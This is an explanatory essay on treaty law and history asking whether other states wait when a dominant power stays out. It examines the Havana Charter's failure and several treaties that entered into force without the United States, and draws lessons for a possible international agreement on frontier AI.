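# Whether one powerful state's absence stops other states from ratifying a treaty, and what that implies for an agreement on frontier AI

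## What it means for one state to stall a treaty

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among three or more states, and it binds only the states that consent to it. Sometimes a very powerful state declines to join. Whether the others go ahead without it matters for any future frontier AI accord, meaning a binding agreement between states on the development of the most capable AI systems. No such accord exists, and most of the leading developers of those systems are American companies, followed by Chinese ones.

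The usual example of failure is the Havana Charter of 1948, which would have created an International Trade Organization. Opposition at home led the Truman administration to stop seeking approval from Congress by the end of 1950. The historian Richard Toye gives this as the chief reason the charter failed. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States.

Yet the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea came into force in 1994 without the United States, and other treaties have done the same. People who argue about which pattern is normal disagree partly over what counts as stalling. A treaty ratified by a hundred states but not by the largest polluter could be considered either a success or a failure. Both sides also have to guess what the other governments would have done if the powerful one had joined, which nobody can observe.

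### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first settle a text and adopt it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties between states, by default requires a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting at a conference. Under this rule, no single state can block a text, however large it is. The treaty then opens for signature. For most multilateral treaties, a state that signs signals that it intends to seek approval at home, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty. It must, however, refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

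Ratification commits a state to a treaty, but the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) distinguishes two uses of the term. A parliament may vote to approve a treaty, which is ratification at the national level. The state commits itself to other states only when its government deposits a signed instrument with the depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records (for more than 550 treaties, the UN Secretary-General). Acceptance and approval have the same effect, as does accession, by which a state joins in one step without having signed. There is generally no deadline for ratifying a treaty after signing it, so a government can leave a signed treaty unratified for thirty years without breaking a rule or giving a reason.

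Ratification also does not bind a state to a treaty until the treaty enters into force. Before then, an early ratifier owes little more than a signatory does, so a government takes on few legal obligations by ratifying while the required number of ratifications is still far off. The government whose ratification would complete that number faces a harder choice, because it would put itself and all the earlier ratifiers under the treaty's obligations, with or without the absent power.

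A treaty's entry-into-force clause sets how many ratifications, or whose, the treaty needs before it binds anyone. Most clauses require only a certain number. The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications, and a 1956 convention on slavery needed two. Other clauses give some states more weight than others. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, needed 55 ratifications, including ratifications from industrial countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A few clauses name the states that must ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until all 44 countries listed in an annex have ratified it.

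According to the United Nations guide to treaties' final clauses, drafters use stricter entry-into-force conditions to bring in from the outset the states with large interests in the subject, the main funders, or the states on which implementation depends. The guide adds that such conditions normally delay entry into force. If a treaty has no entry-into-force clause, the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent, which would give each of them a veto. No treaty deposited with the Secretary-General has ever used this fallback, which shows how unworkable it would be.

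Some treaties with a high threshold for entry into force let willing states put them into force provisionally among themselves. Commodity agreements often begin this way. In the early 2000s, the United Nations counted six international cocoa agreements from 1972 onwards, five of which had never definitively entered into force.

### Legal veto, waiting and low coverage

If the state with the largest fishing fleet stays out of a treaty that limits tuna catches, there are three ways its absence can stop the treaty from working.

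A state may hold a legal veto, meaning that the other states cannot satisfy the entry-into-force clause without it. For example, the tuna treaty takes effect only when each of the ten largest fishing states has ratified, and nine have. A veto is harder to spot when the clause weighs states by their share of the catch instead of listing them. If ratifying states must account for 55 percent of the catch, any state with more than 45 percent can block the treaty alone. A large state below that level can still give others a veto by staying out. If the absent state lands 35 percent, the others can still bring the treaty into force with their combined 65 percent, but each remaining state with more than 10 percent gains a veto.

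A second possibility is that the other states wait, holding back their ratifications even though the rules would let them go ahead. *For example, any twenty ratifications would bring the tuna treaty into force, but thirty governments that have signed it wait for the government with the largest fleet to act.* The obstacle is what the governments expect from one another, not anything in the treaty's text, and it can disappear within a week if enough of them change their minds.

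The other states may also ratify the treaty and bring it into force, but with coverage too low for it to work. Coverage is the share of the regulated activity, such as trade, emissions or computing power, that lies within states bound by the treaty. For example, forty states ratify the tuna treaty, but the absent state's fleet still lands most of the tuna. The parties have few legal remedies, because under the United Nations convention a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), write that the absence of key powers can keep a treaty from dealing with its problem even if many small and medium states join. They take this point from earlier legal scholarship and do not test it. It surely applies more to some subjects than to others. A human rights treaty protects people in the states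 that ratify it even if other states stay out, but a catch limit may not save the fish if most of the catch falls outside it.

Drafters can trade one of these problems for another. A clause that requires ratifying states to account for a high share of the activity prevents the treaty from taking effect with low coverage, but it gives a veto to any state with a large enough share. Requiring only a set number of ratifications removes the veto, but the treaty may then take effect without the state that matters most. Governments that foresee this may wait to ratify, so the treaty may never take effect even though no single state can block it.

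### Forms of absence

An absent state is an influential state that has not joined the treaty, and it can be absent in several ways. It may never sign, in which case it has no duties under the treaty and has given other governments no signal that it will ever join.

A state may sign a treaty but not ratify it, and other governments then cannot easily tell whether ratification will come late or never. The United States signed the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, and Barack Obama, as a senator, joined in a letter urging President Bush to send it to the Senate. Six years into Obama's own presidency, Kelley and Pevehouse report, it was still at the State Department. A signatory can end the uncertainty, along with its duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, by declaring that it does not intend to join. The United Nations guide cites the notifications from the United States and Israel on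 the International Criminal Court as examples.

A state may also join a treaty and later withdraw. Many treaties set out a procedure for this. If a treaty does not, the state must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. According to the United Nations handbook, a treaty already in force remains so even if the number of parties drops below the original threshold, unless its text provides otherwise. A state that could have blocked the treaty by never ratifying therefore cannot ordinarily end it by leaving, although its exit reduces the treaty's coverage and may unsettle the other parties.

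Campaigning against a treaty differs from all of these because it is directed at other governments. A state that has never signed may ignore the treaty for decades, or it may press its allies to stay out. If the allies do stay out, that pressure explains their decision at least as well as the state's own absence does.

A state can also follow a treaty's rules without ratifying it. The United States has not ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, but Kelley and Pevehouse list the convention among the regimes in which the country takes an active part and complies. In such cases, counting parties understates the share of the relevant activity that follows the treaty's rules.

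### How to tell whether absence caused a delay

Where a state holds a legal veto, the treaty's text and list of ratifications are usually enough to tell whether that state is stalling it, but they do not always show that one state alone is responsible. If four of the ten fishing states on the tuna treaty's list have not ratified, ratification by just one of them would not bring the treaty into force. Blaming the largest means guessing what the other three would do if it ratified.

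Waiting is harder to establish because it is a claim about motives, and slowness alone is weak evidence of motive. In Kelley and Pevehouse's data, American presidents took 1.8 years on average to send a signed multilateral treaty to the Senate, and the Senate took another two years to consent. The longest delays were 43 years at the first stage and 41 at the second. Kelley and Pevehouse propose domestic causes, none of which involves waiting for a stronger country to go first. Other governments also have crowded agendas, so their delays may have similar causes.

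Better evidence comes from dated statements by the governments that held back. If a minister tells parliament, while the powerful state is still deciding, that her government will ratify once that state does, that is good evidence that her government is waiting. The same statement is less convincing five years later, because a great power's absence is a convenient excuse. It also matters who is speaking. The New Zealand newspaper The Press wrote in *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951) that other countries could do little by ratifying the Havana Charter without full American participation. The article dates from the period, but it gives a newspaper's view rather than a cabinet's, and the paper printed it after Washington had dropped the charter.

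Conditions in other countries' laws are stronger evidence still. A conditional ratification, or a conditional approval by a parliament, takes effect only if certain named states also ratify. Legislators who write such a condition state in advance that their decision depends on those states, and the condition is awkward to reverse. However, it may be a bargaining move, and if it names two or three states, it does not show which of them mattered.

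The last piece of evidence is a comparison with what the other states would have done anyway, which can only be estimated indirectly. One can ask how quickly the same governments ratified similar treaties that the powerful state did join, whether their ratifications cluster after it joins, or whether its closest partners hold back more than other countries do. All of these comparisons can mislead if the states have a shared reason for staying out. If a treaty is expensive or badly drafted, the powerful state and the smaller ones may each stay out for that reason, and the result would look the same as if the smaller states had followed the powerful one.

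### Why the absent state is so often the United States

Under the American constitution, the president may sign a treaty but can ratify it only after two-thirds of the Senate consents. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat it. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and in December 2012 it rejected a convention on disability. A treaty can also stall without being rejected. Kelley and Pevehouse gathered 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed and that needed the Senate's consent, most of them since 1967. Presidents sent 320 of these to the Senate, and the United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the 352.

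Some of the remaining quarter lacked the votes. Others had the votes and stalled anyway. The Law of the Sea convention, for example, which President Clinton sent to the Senate in 1994, has at times had the support of more than two-thirds of senators. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that such treaties stall because they use up floor time and political capital that presidents and senators would rather spend on domestic laws. A handful of determined opponents, too few to defeat a treaty in a vote, can make it so time-consuming that the leadership never schedules it.

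One surprising result in their statistics fits this account. Presidents took longer to send treaties to the Senate when their own party held more seats in Congress, by nearly a quarter for a typical increase in seats. The measure of opportunity cost is indirect, and because the study covers only the United States, it is not evidence that other countries have a better record. But it suggests that foreign governments should not treat a friendly Senate majority as a strong sign that the president will submit a treaty soon.

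The two-thirds rule does not explain every American absence. Trade agreements usually pass through both houses of Congress as ordinary legislation, without a two-thirds requirement, and President Truman submitted the Havana Charter to both houses in April 1949 (Truman Library, 1949). American absences also attract notice because the United States often leads the negotiations, so other governments have built the treaty around a country that then does not join.

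Which state is dominant depends on the treaty's subject, so the question is not only about the United States. For tuna, it is the state with the largest fishing fleet. For frontier AI, the United States comes first and China second, and an agreement could stall if either stayed out.

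## The case that others wait: the Havana Charter, 1948–1951

There is unusually direct evidence that other governments made their decision on the Havana Charter depend on the United States. Australia wrote its condition into a statute, and a British minister set out his government's in a confidential Cabinet paper while Congress had yet to decide.

### What the Charter would have created

President Truman told Congress, in a message held by the Truman Library (1949), that the Charter would lay down a code of conduct for world trade and create an agency within the United Nations, the International Trade Organization (ITO), to help carry it out. The code covered far more than tariffs, and the text in the University of Oslo's *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* (1948) has chapters on employment, economic development, cartels and commodity agreements as well as commercial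 policy. According to Toye's *The International Trade Organization*, governments could also have taken disputes to the International Court of Justice, whose recommendations would have been binding.

The project began in the United States. *The United States, the ITO, and the WTO* (Eichengreen and Odell, 1996) traces it to committees of officials that met in Washington from 1943 to 1945. Britain agreed to co-sponsor the proposals, and a preparatory committee worked on drafts in London in 1946 and Geneva in 1947. At Geneva, 23 countries also negotiated tariff cuts and concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which they meant to use only until the ITO took over.

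The final conference opened in Havana in November 1947 and ended on 24 March 1948. According to *International Trade Organization*, a summary in the journal *International Organization*, 53 of the 56 eligible governments signed its Final Act, including the United States and Britain. Of the other three, Argentina and Poland had announced they would abstain, and the Turkish delegation was still waiting for instructions. The Soviet Union did not take part. Signing committed a delegation only to submit the Charter to its government.

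Article 103 of the Charter set out three ways for it to enter into force. In the first year, it would take effect sixty days after a majority of the signatories, or 27 governments, had deposited acceptances. New Zealand's delegation calculated, in a report held by the archive Papers Past, that the 27 acceptances would therefore have to arrive by 24 January 1949. After the first year, twenty acceptances would be enough. If the Charter was still not in force by 30 September 1949, the Secretary-General of the United Nations was to call together the governments that had deposited acceptances to decide "whether and on what conditions" they wished to bring it into force, according to the text, also at Papers Past.

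The clause named no state and gave no extra weight to large traders, so the United States had no legal veto. Fifty-two other governments had signed, and any twenty of them could have brought the Charter into force from the spring of 1949. From that October, a smaller group could have discussed doing so.

### An Australian statute and a British Cabinet paper

Australia acted first, with its *International Trade Organization Act 1948*, which became law on 17 December 1948. The Act approved the deposit of an Australian acceptance, but section 4(2) withheld that approval until the United Kingdom and the United States had each deposited their own. The condition was strict, because the government could not drop it without going back to Parliament or defying it.

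The same condition applied to Australia's full acceptance of GATT. Australia, like the other members, was already applying GATT, but only provisionally. The Australian government was evidently willing to follow trade rules alongside Britain and the United States, but Parliament did not want it to commit more firmly before they did.

Other governments seem to have waited without passing a law about it. *International Trade Organization* (1949), a summary in *International Organization* from spring 1949, reported that countries other than Australia were awaiting action by the United States. A New Zealand government department gave a slightly different account in its report for the year to March 1949, held by Papers Past. It wrote that no government had yet accepted the charter and that smaller countries were deferring action until "the major Powers" did. New Zealand was one of those smaller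 countries, so its officials had some first-hand knowledge. But neither account names the waiting countries or shows how many governments held back for this reason.

On 10 May 1949 Harold Wilson, the British minister responsible for trade, circulated the Board of Trade's *The Havana Charter for an International Trade Organisation* (1949) to the Cabinet. He wrote that British acceptance had "necessarily remained in abeyance for the past year" while the American government decided whether to recommend the Charter to Congress. Truman had now recommended it. Wilson added that British acceptance was "in any case conditional on" American acceptance, as Britain had already made clear. He thought the odds that Congress would approve the Charter were fairly good, but not overwhelming.

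Wilson strongly recommended that Britain accept. He expected the Charter to have little effect on British trade in the short run and probably to help it in the long run. His main argument was diplomatic. Nearly sixty countries had agreed on a text that began as an American initiative, and a British refusal would strengthen isolationists in the United States. If Britain and the United States accepted, the Charter would need eighteen more acceptances to reach the required twenty, and he had little doubt that other countries would supply them. Canada was likely to seek its parliament's approval soon. The Charter would then enter into force around the end of 1949.

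He also had a plan in case Congress refused. The government would put down a motion approving the Charter around Whitsun, in early June, before Congress voted. Parliament would not debate the motion until the government knew that the United States would accept. If Congress then rejected the Charter, Britain would have lost nothing and Congress would bear "the full onus of killing" the project.

That plan is a reason for some caution, since a government that wants to avoid blame has a motive to exaggerate how much its decision depends on another government. But Wilson was writing confidentially to colleagues who did not need an excuse, and he was urging them to accept. The paper is also only one minister's recommendation, which the Cabinet had not yet agreed to. However, when Wilson wrote that Britain would not go ahead without the United States, he was reporting a position the government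 had already taken.

The Australian Act named both Britain and the United States, so on its own it leaves open which of them mattered. Britain's condition largely answers that. If the United States refused, Britain would stay out as a matter of policy and Australia as a matter of law. If the United States accepted, Britain could follow within months, and British acceptance would free the Australian government to act. American acceptance was necessary but not sufficient for all three countries to join, because Britain could still have rejected the Charter, and Wilson believed that there would then be no ITO.

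### Waiting for Congress, 1949–1950

Congress did not act in the summer of 1949. That July, representatives of the governments concerned met informally and discussed the third route in Article 103, which would open at the end of September. Wilson told the British Parliament the following April that the representatives had generally agreed that using this route would serve "no useful purpose" at that time (Hansard, 1950).

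This is the closest the governments came to deciding together to wait. They had a lawful way to consider going ahead as a smaller group, and they set it aside more than two months before it became available. Wilson did not explain why, but the Charter was then before Congress, and a smaller group that went ahead would have started an organisation without knowing whether the United States, its main sponsor, would join.

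On 31 October 1949 Eric Wyndham White, the executive secretary of the commission preparing for the ITO, sent the signatories a questionnaire asking when they expected to submit the Charter to their legislatures and when they expected to finish. *International Trade Organization* (1950), another summary in *International Organization*, reports that only Australia and Liberia had completed ratification by that date. Among the governments that had answered an earlier inquiry, the United States, Denmark, France and Norway had submitted the Charter, and three more said they would do so soon.

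Denmark, France and Norway had begun their domestic procedures before Congress reached a decision, which doesn't fit a simple account in which every state waited for the United States to act. But none of the three had deposited an acceptance by April 1950, and a government could begin the procedure while still intending to wait before finishing it. Wilson, for example, had proposed putting a motion before Parliament early and delaying the debate.

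It is not certain that any government ever deposited an acceptance. Wilson told Parliament that month that one government, Liberia, had done so, but according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*, none did. The United Nations is the better authority on what was deposited, because the Secretary-General was the depositary. Perhaps Liberia completed its procedure at home but its instrument never reached him. The journal's summary is consistent with this, since it lists both Liberia and Australia as having completed ratification, and Australia had deposited nothing. However, Wilson carefully distinguished Liberia's deposit from Australia's conditional authorisation, so he does not seem to have confused the two stages. The conflict remains unresolved, but either way the Charter was at least nineteen acceptances short two years after the conference.

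### Why Congress never approved the Charter

Toye largely accepts the economist William Diebold's 1952 explanation. Protectionists opposed the Charter because they feared an international body would infringe American sovereignty. Many supporters of freer trade also opposed it, because they thought it contained too many exceptions. The National Association of Manufacturers, for example, favoured some kind of trade organisation but believed this one would do more harm than good. Parts of organised labour were against it too.

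American businesses had also asked for rules to protect their investments abroad, but were disappointed with what they got. The Charter forbade governments to seize foreign property except on "just", "reasonable" or "appropriate" conditions. Eichengreen and Odell point out that this wording could weaken existing protection, because the United States had never before accepted that expropriation might be justified.

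The administration did not push very hard for the Charter. Will Clayton, who had led the American delegation at Havana, had left the government, and Dean Acheson, who became Secretary of State in 1949, supported the Charter with less conviction. Toye doubts that a better publicity campaign would have changed the result. Eichengreen and Odell are more willing to think that an all-out effort by Truman might have succeeded, but he chose to use his political influence on other matters. The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 then filled Congress's schedule with emergency business.

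The US State Department's *Concern of the Department of State regarding the renewal by the Congress* lists a memorandum that Acheson sent Truman on 20 November 1950. By the next day, Washington had told its delegation at the GATT talks in Torquay, England, what the president had decided, but it had not yet officially told other governments. The executive committee of the ITO's preparatory commission, on which the United States sat, met in Torquay on 24 November. According to Hansard (1951), it discussed the commission's unpaid loans in view of the "continued uncertainty" over whether the organisation would come into being.

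The uncertainty ended with a telegram of 4 December, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950). In it, Acheson told American diplomats that the administration would not ask Congress again to approve the ITO and would work to strengthen GATT instead. One reason he suggested they give foreign governments was the need to avoid prolonged consideration by legislatures in various countries. But Britain's Parliament had not debated the Charter because its government was waiting for Congress, so American delay had helped to create the problem Acheson cited.

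Britain followed two months later. On 8 February 1951 Wilson told Parliament that he saw no prospect of an effective ITO (Hansard, 1951). He cited the American announcement and said that in these circumstances the government "would not in any case" recommend ratification. Reginald Maudling, who held Wilson's old post in 1959, answered a similar question in Parliament that year by saying that Britain had concluded there was no prospect of an ITO once it was clear that the United States would not ratify (Hansard, 1959).

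The Cabinet paper suggests that this was more than an excuse made afterwards. In May 1949, before anyone knew the outcome, Wilson privately told his colleagues that two events would make the government reconsider, and one was rejection of the Charter by the American administration or Congress. He gave Parliament the same reason in 1951.

### What the Charter was worth without the United States

Other governments had good reason to wait. In a trade agreement, each government limits its own tariffs, quotas and subsidies in exchange for others limiting theirs. The United States had the most to offer. Eichengreen and Odell note that other countries especially valued access to its market during the postwar dollar shortage, when they needed dollars and had few ways to earn them. Under a Charter without the United States, members would have restricted their own trade policies and received no American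 commitments in return.

The restrictions mattered more to some governments than to others. In May 1948 Clair Wilcox, Clayton's deputy at Havana, told a private audience of American advisers that the Charter was "very one-sided". In his view, it limited many things that other countries were doing and wanted to continue, while the United States gave up only things it did not intend to do anyway. Toye warns that Wilcox was presenting the deal as favourably as he could. But if he was even roughly right, the other signatories had accepted real limits on their policies, and much of what they received in return depended on American membership.

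Only the United States could give Britain one of the benefits it expected from the Charter. Under Section 9 of the 1945 American loan agreement, Britain had promised not to discriminate in its import controls. American officials had agreed that the Charter's more flexible rules would replace Section 9 once the Charter took effect. Britain could then openly favour imports from countries that did not require payment in scarce dollars. But Wilson warned that the promise would not be secure until Congress approved the Charter. The benefit was modest, because a private understanding already let Britain discriminate covertly.

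Even without the United States, twenty governments could have applied the Charter to a good deal of commerce. Trade with the Commonwealth and Empire made up nearly half of Britain's merchandise trade in the late 1940s, and about 43 percent of Western Europe's trade in 1948 was within the region, according to Eichengreen and Odell. But governments had other ways to promote this trade. Britain had lower tariffs for the Empire, and European governments were building a regional payments system that let them liberalize trade with one another while still restricting imports from elsewhere. For governments that wanted to cooperate without the United States and save dollars, these arrangements were more convenient than a Charter designed largely to end trade discrimination.

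The commodity chapter supports the same conclusion. Acheson noted in his telegram that its rules were already operating on an interim basis through a resolution of the UN's Economic and Social Council. Governments did not have to ratify the whole Charter to keep the part they found useful.

### Britain's doubts and the Havana compromises

All this supports the view that other states waited for the United States. But some had doubts of their own, and the Charter might have failed even if Congress had approved it.

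Britain's doubts began before the Havana conference. In July and August 1947 a crisis over making sterling convertible drained the country's dollar reserves. Toye argues that the crisis weakened Britain's commitment to the ITO. The government warned publicly that it would have to use methods that might appear to conflict with the draft Charter. British officials also doubted that the United States would cut its own tariffs enough for the organisation to succeed. At Havana they asked for more time before the rules against discrimination applied to Britain, and found themselves isolated. They ended the conference downbeat, while Clayton was jubilant.

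The Cabinet paper reflects these concerns. Besides American rejection, the other event that would make Britain reconsider was a serious worsening of its balance of payments. Wilson judged in May 1949 that this had not happened, and that Britain's difficulties were still compatible with the Charter if the ITO interpreted its rules reasonably. British behaviour at the GATT meeting in Annecy, France, that summer suggests how much would have depended on interpretation. Willoughby, the head of the American delegation, complained in his *Confidential Report by the Chairman of the United States Delegation* (1949) that Britain had put strong pressure on South Africa to discriminate against goods priced in dollars, which he called a "callous disregard" for the aims of GATT. He was hardly neutral, but he was describing the practice that the Charter was supposed to end.

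There was also opposition in Parliament. When GATT came up in the House of Commons in February 1951, Robert Boothby asked whether it was time "to put a stop to all this nonsense", according to Hansard. The government needed only a resolution of both Houses to accept the Charter, so scattered hostility might not have stopped it. In the summer of 1949, Britain was likely, though far from certain, to accept the Charter if the United States did. The evidence for this weakens with each later month, because the Cabinet paper describes only the position in May.

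The compromises at Havana gave governments another reason to hesitate. More than half of the countries there considered themselves economically underdeveloped and wanted freedom to protect new industries with import quotas. To get an agreement, the American delegation conceded that the ITO would automatically approve such quotas in certain cases. It also agreed to allow new regional preferences. British negotiators disliked the concessions on quotas, which threatened their exports, and the exceptions gave American critics a reason to oppose the whole Charter. Britain and the United States may therefore both have held back because they disliked the text, not because one was following the other.

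This explains less about the countries that had won the concessions. There were enough of them to supply twenty acceptances without Britain or the United States, yet at most one of the poorer signatories, Liberia, deposited one. If objections to the text were the main problem, these governments should have been the most eager to ratify. Their inaction fits the argument about exchange better. Permission to use quotas is valuable to a country inside a system of rules, because it can keep its own protection while benefiting from the others' restraint. Outside the system, it can use quotas without permission. The value of the exemption therefore depended on rich countries joining, above all the United States. This is an inference, since no set of cabinet papers from Latin America or India confirms that their governments reasoned this way.

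### GATT made failure cheap

GATT is the strongest competing explanation, because it had already given most of the large trading countries what they most wanted from the Charter. At Geneva in 1947 they completed 123 sets of bilateral negotiations covering about 50,000 items, and Eichengreen and Odell put the average tariff cut at 35 percent. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman* (1947), the participants had handled three-quarters of the world's trade before the war. Wilson wrote in his Cabinet paper that the Geneva bargain was certainly to Britain's immediate advantage, but that the Charter itself would only probably bring a gain in the long run.

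Governments kept these benefits while the Charter awaited ratification. The negotiators had not made GATT conditional on the ITO, and Eichengreen and Odell suggest that the outcome might have been different if they had. A country would then have had to accept the Charter to keep the tariff cuts. Membership of GATT grew in the meantime. By August 1949, 34 countries had completed another 133 bilateral negotiations at Annecy, according to *International Trade Organization (Interim Commission)* (1949). By February 1951, GATT had 39 members, which accounted for 80 percent of world trade, The Press reported.

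GATT was also an easier commitment. Britain applied it provisionally and could leave at sixty days' notice. In the United States, the president could join and cut tariffs under existing law, without asking Congress to approve a new organisation. The historian Kristina Minkova concludes that signing GATT largely offset the political and reputational damage to the United States of failing to secure the Charter. Other governments had a similar reason not to bring the Charter into force on their own, since they could keep negotiating tariffs with the Americans through GATT.

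GATT was a weak substitute for the Charter in some respects. It had no permanent secretariat and did not deal with cartels or commodity prices. Willoughby reported in November 1949 that the United States had deliberately kept GATT from becoming an organisation until Congress acted on the Charter, and that its meetings were slow and difficult as a result. The longer Congress delayed, the more this policy held back GATT as well. Once Truman dropped the Charter, his administration promised to give GATT the permanent staff and machinery it had previously resisted.

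The Havana Charter is a less general precedent than it first appears, because governments could abandon it and still have a trade agreement that included the United States. Australia and Britain did make their acceptance depend on the United States, and Britain gave up on the Charter when the Americans did. But in December 1950 the United States asked other governments to continue cooperating on trade through GATT, to which it already belonged. GATT with the United States was plainly a better option than the Charter without it. Some of the same governments might have ratified the Charter if the alternative had been no trade agreement at all.

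## The case that others go ahead: treaties in force without the United States

When governments gave up on the Havana Charter, they still had GATT, which included the United States. Later treaties often had no such fallback, and many governments ratified them without waiting for the United States. The landmine ban, the statute of the International Criminal Court and the High Seas Treaty all took effect without it. The Paris Agreement on climate change kept its other members both times the United States left. The Law of the Sea convention is a mixed case, because most industrial countries stayed out along with the United States for twelve years and then joined without it.

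| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Parties in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea convention | 60 | December 1982 | November 1994 | about 170 |
| Ottawa Convention (landmines) | 40 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 162 |
| Rome Statute (Criminal Court) | 60 | July 1998 | July 2002 | 125 |
| Paris Agreement | 55, with 55% of world emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 | 194 |
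| High Seas Treaty | 60 | September 2023 | January 2026 | at least 100 |

The United States had a legal veto over the nuclear test ban, but not over any of these treaties or the Havana Charter. After its first year, the Charter needed only twenty acceptances, fewer than any treaty in the table required. An easy entry-into-force clause therefore cannot explain why these treaties succeeded and the Charter failed.

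### The landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer antipersonnel mines. A conference in Oslo concluded the text on 18 September 1997, and it opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*. The United States did not sign. Burkina Faso became the fortieth state to ratify in September 1998, and the Arms Control Association's *The Road to 40* (1998) lists 45 states that had joined by the end of that month. The association reported that 67 had joined by the time the convention took effect on 1 March 1999.

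The convention entered into force fifteen months after it opened for signature. Four ministers marked the fortieth ratification with a statement, reproduced by the disarmament research group the Acronym Institute, that called the pace "very rapid" compared with many other treaties. They also called on all countries to join, so they plainly wanted the absent powers to take part, but they had not delayed the convention to wait for them.

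No great power led the work. According to the Acronym Institute, Austria contributed the draft text, Norway hosted the main negotiations and South Africa chaired them. Canada pressed for a result before the end of 1997 and hosted the signing. The Havana Charter, by contrast, had depended on the United States as its main sponsor.

In 1999 Washington planned to seek a ban on mine transfers at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN negotiating body that included Russia and China and made decisions by consensus. The ban would have stopped governments from exporting mines, but not from laying them. Some Ottawa signatories warned that they would walk out if the talks seemed to undermine the convention, according to the Arms Control Association. In 1950 other governments had accepted GATT as the American alternative to the Charter, but these signatories already had an agreement that they preferred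 to the one Washington was offering.

### The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute is a better test of whether governments will act after the United States has made its reluctance clear. The United States was one of seven states that voted against the statute when the conference adopted it on 17 July 1998. By the signature deadline of 31 December 2000, 139 states had signed, according to the Peace and Justice Initiative's *Entry into force*. President Clinton signed at the end of that period, shortly before leaving office. But he said he would advise his successor not to send the statute to the Senate until American concerns were "satisfied", according to a passage quoted in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*.

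After that, no government could reasonably expect the United States to ratify soon, but others went ahead anyway. The Dutch government's treaty database, *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, shows that Argentina ratified in February 2001, Andorra in April and Antigua and Barbuda in June. On 11 April 2002 ten countries ratified together at a United Nations ceremony, bringing the total to the required sixty, according to the encyclopedia article *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*. Because they acted together, no single government had to be the one that brought the treaty into force.

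The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court took effect on 1 July 2002. In a law passed that year, the United States declared that it was not a party to the statute and would "not be bound by any of its terms". Other countries continued to join long afterwards. Armenia, for example, signed in 1999 and ratified in November 2023.

The court has 125 members, but ABC Color's *Los países afrontan en La Haya el dilema* (2026) lists six that announced or formalised their departure this year: Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Niger, Tajikistan and Venezuela. Withdrawal takes effect after a year, and membership could fall to 119 if all six leave and no other state joins. The military governments of Niger and Burkina Faso accused the court of being misused or politicised, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026), which notes that both face condemnation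 for atrocities by their own forces. Neither complaint was about the United States being outside the court. Chad's decision followed a request from Washington, but because that is American pressure, it is weak evidence about the effect of absence alone. Hungary had also begun to withdraw but halted the process in May 2026, according to Erkul Dayanc's *ICC assembly welcomes Hungary's decision to remain party to Rome Statute* (2026).

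### The High Seas Treaty

The most recent case is the High Seas Treaty, which covers the ocean beyond any country's jurisdiction. It lets its members create protected areas there and requires environmental assessments of planned activities. United Nations members adopted it in June 2023, and the United States signed that September but has not ratified. Morocco became the sixtieth state to ratify on 19 September 2025, according to UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). That started a 120-day countdown, and the treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*.

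More than twenty other states ratified the High Seas Treaty during the countdown to its entry into force. The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?* counted 83 ratifications on the eve of that date, including those of China and Japan. Six more countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, deposited their ratifications in one week the following September, bringing the total to 100, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

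One reason for joining then was to get a vote at the first conference of the parties, which will meet in January 2027 to settle how the treaty's institutions work. Only parties can vote, though the United States can attend as an observer. Once a treaty is certain to take effect, a government that waits for an absent power gives up its say in the rules and gets nothing in return unless that power eventually joins.

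Germany, Canada and Australia, all close American allies, each took about three years to ratify. Nothing had changed in Washington before they did, which suggests they were not waiting for the United States. The delay more likely came from domestic work. Germany, for example, had adopted comprehensive national legislation to carry out the treaty.

American absence may still weaken the treaty. *Governing the Unowned Ocean*, a law review article, warns that companies and ships could avoid the rules by operating through countries that have not joined. It also notes that the United States will have little formal influence over how members report on their activities or design protected areas. But it concludes that with China, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the European Union as members, the treaty is "no longer a small-coalition project".

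### The Paris Agreement after two American withdrawals

The Paris Agreement gives a different kind of evidence, because the United States belonged to it when it took effect in 2016. Other governments later had to decide whether to follow the United States out. Staying in is easier than joining without the United States, because a government that does nothing remains a party.

President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, and it took effect on 4 November 2020. President Biden brought the United States back in February 2021. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The Washington Post's *Argentina President Javier Milei considers exiting Paris agreement with Trump* reported that no other country left after the first withdrawal. Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* reported that André Corrêa do Lago,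 who presided over the 2025 UN climate conference, said on 12 November 2026 that none had left after the second either. He has an interest in presenting climate cooperation as healthy, but his claim is easy to check. In January, The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement* had named Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only other countries outside the agreement. None of the three had ever joined.

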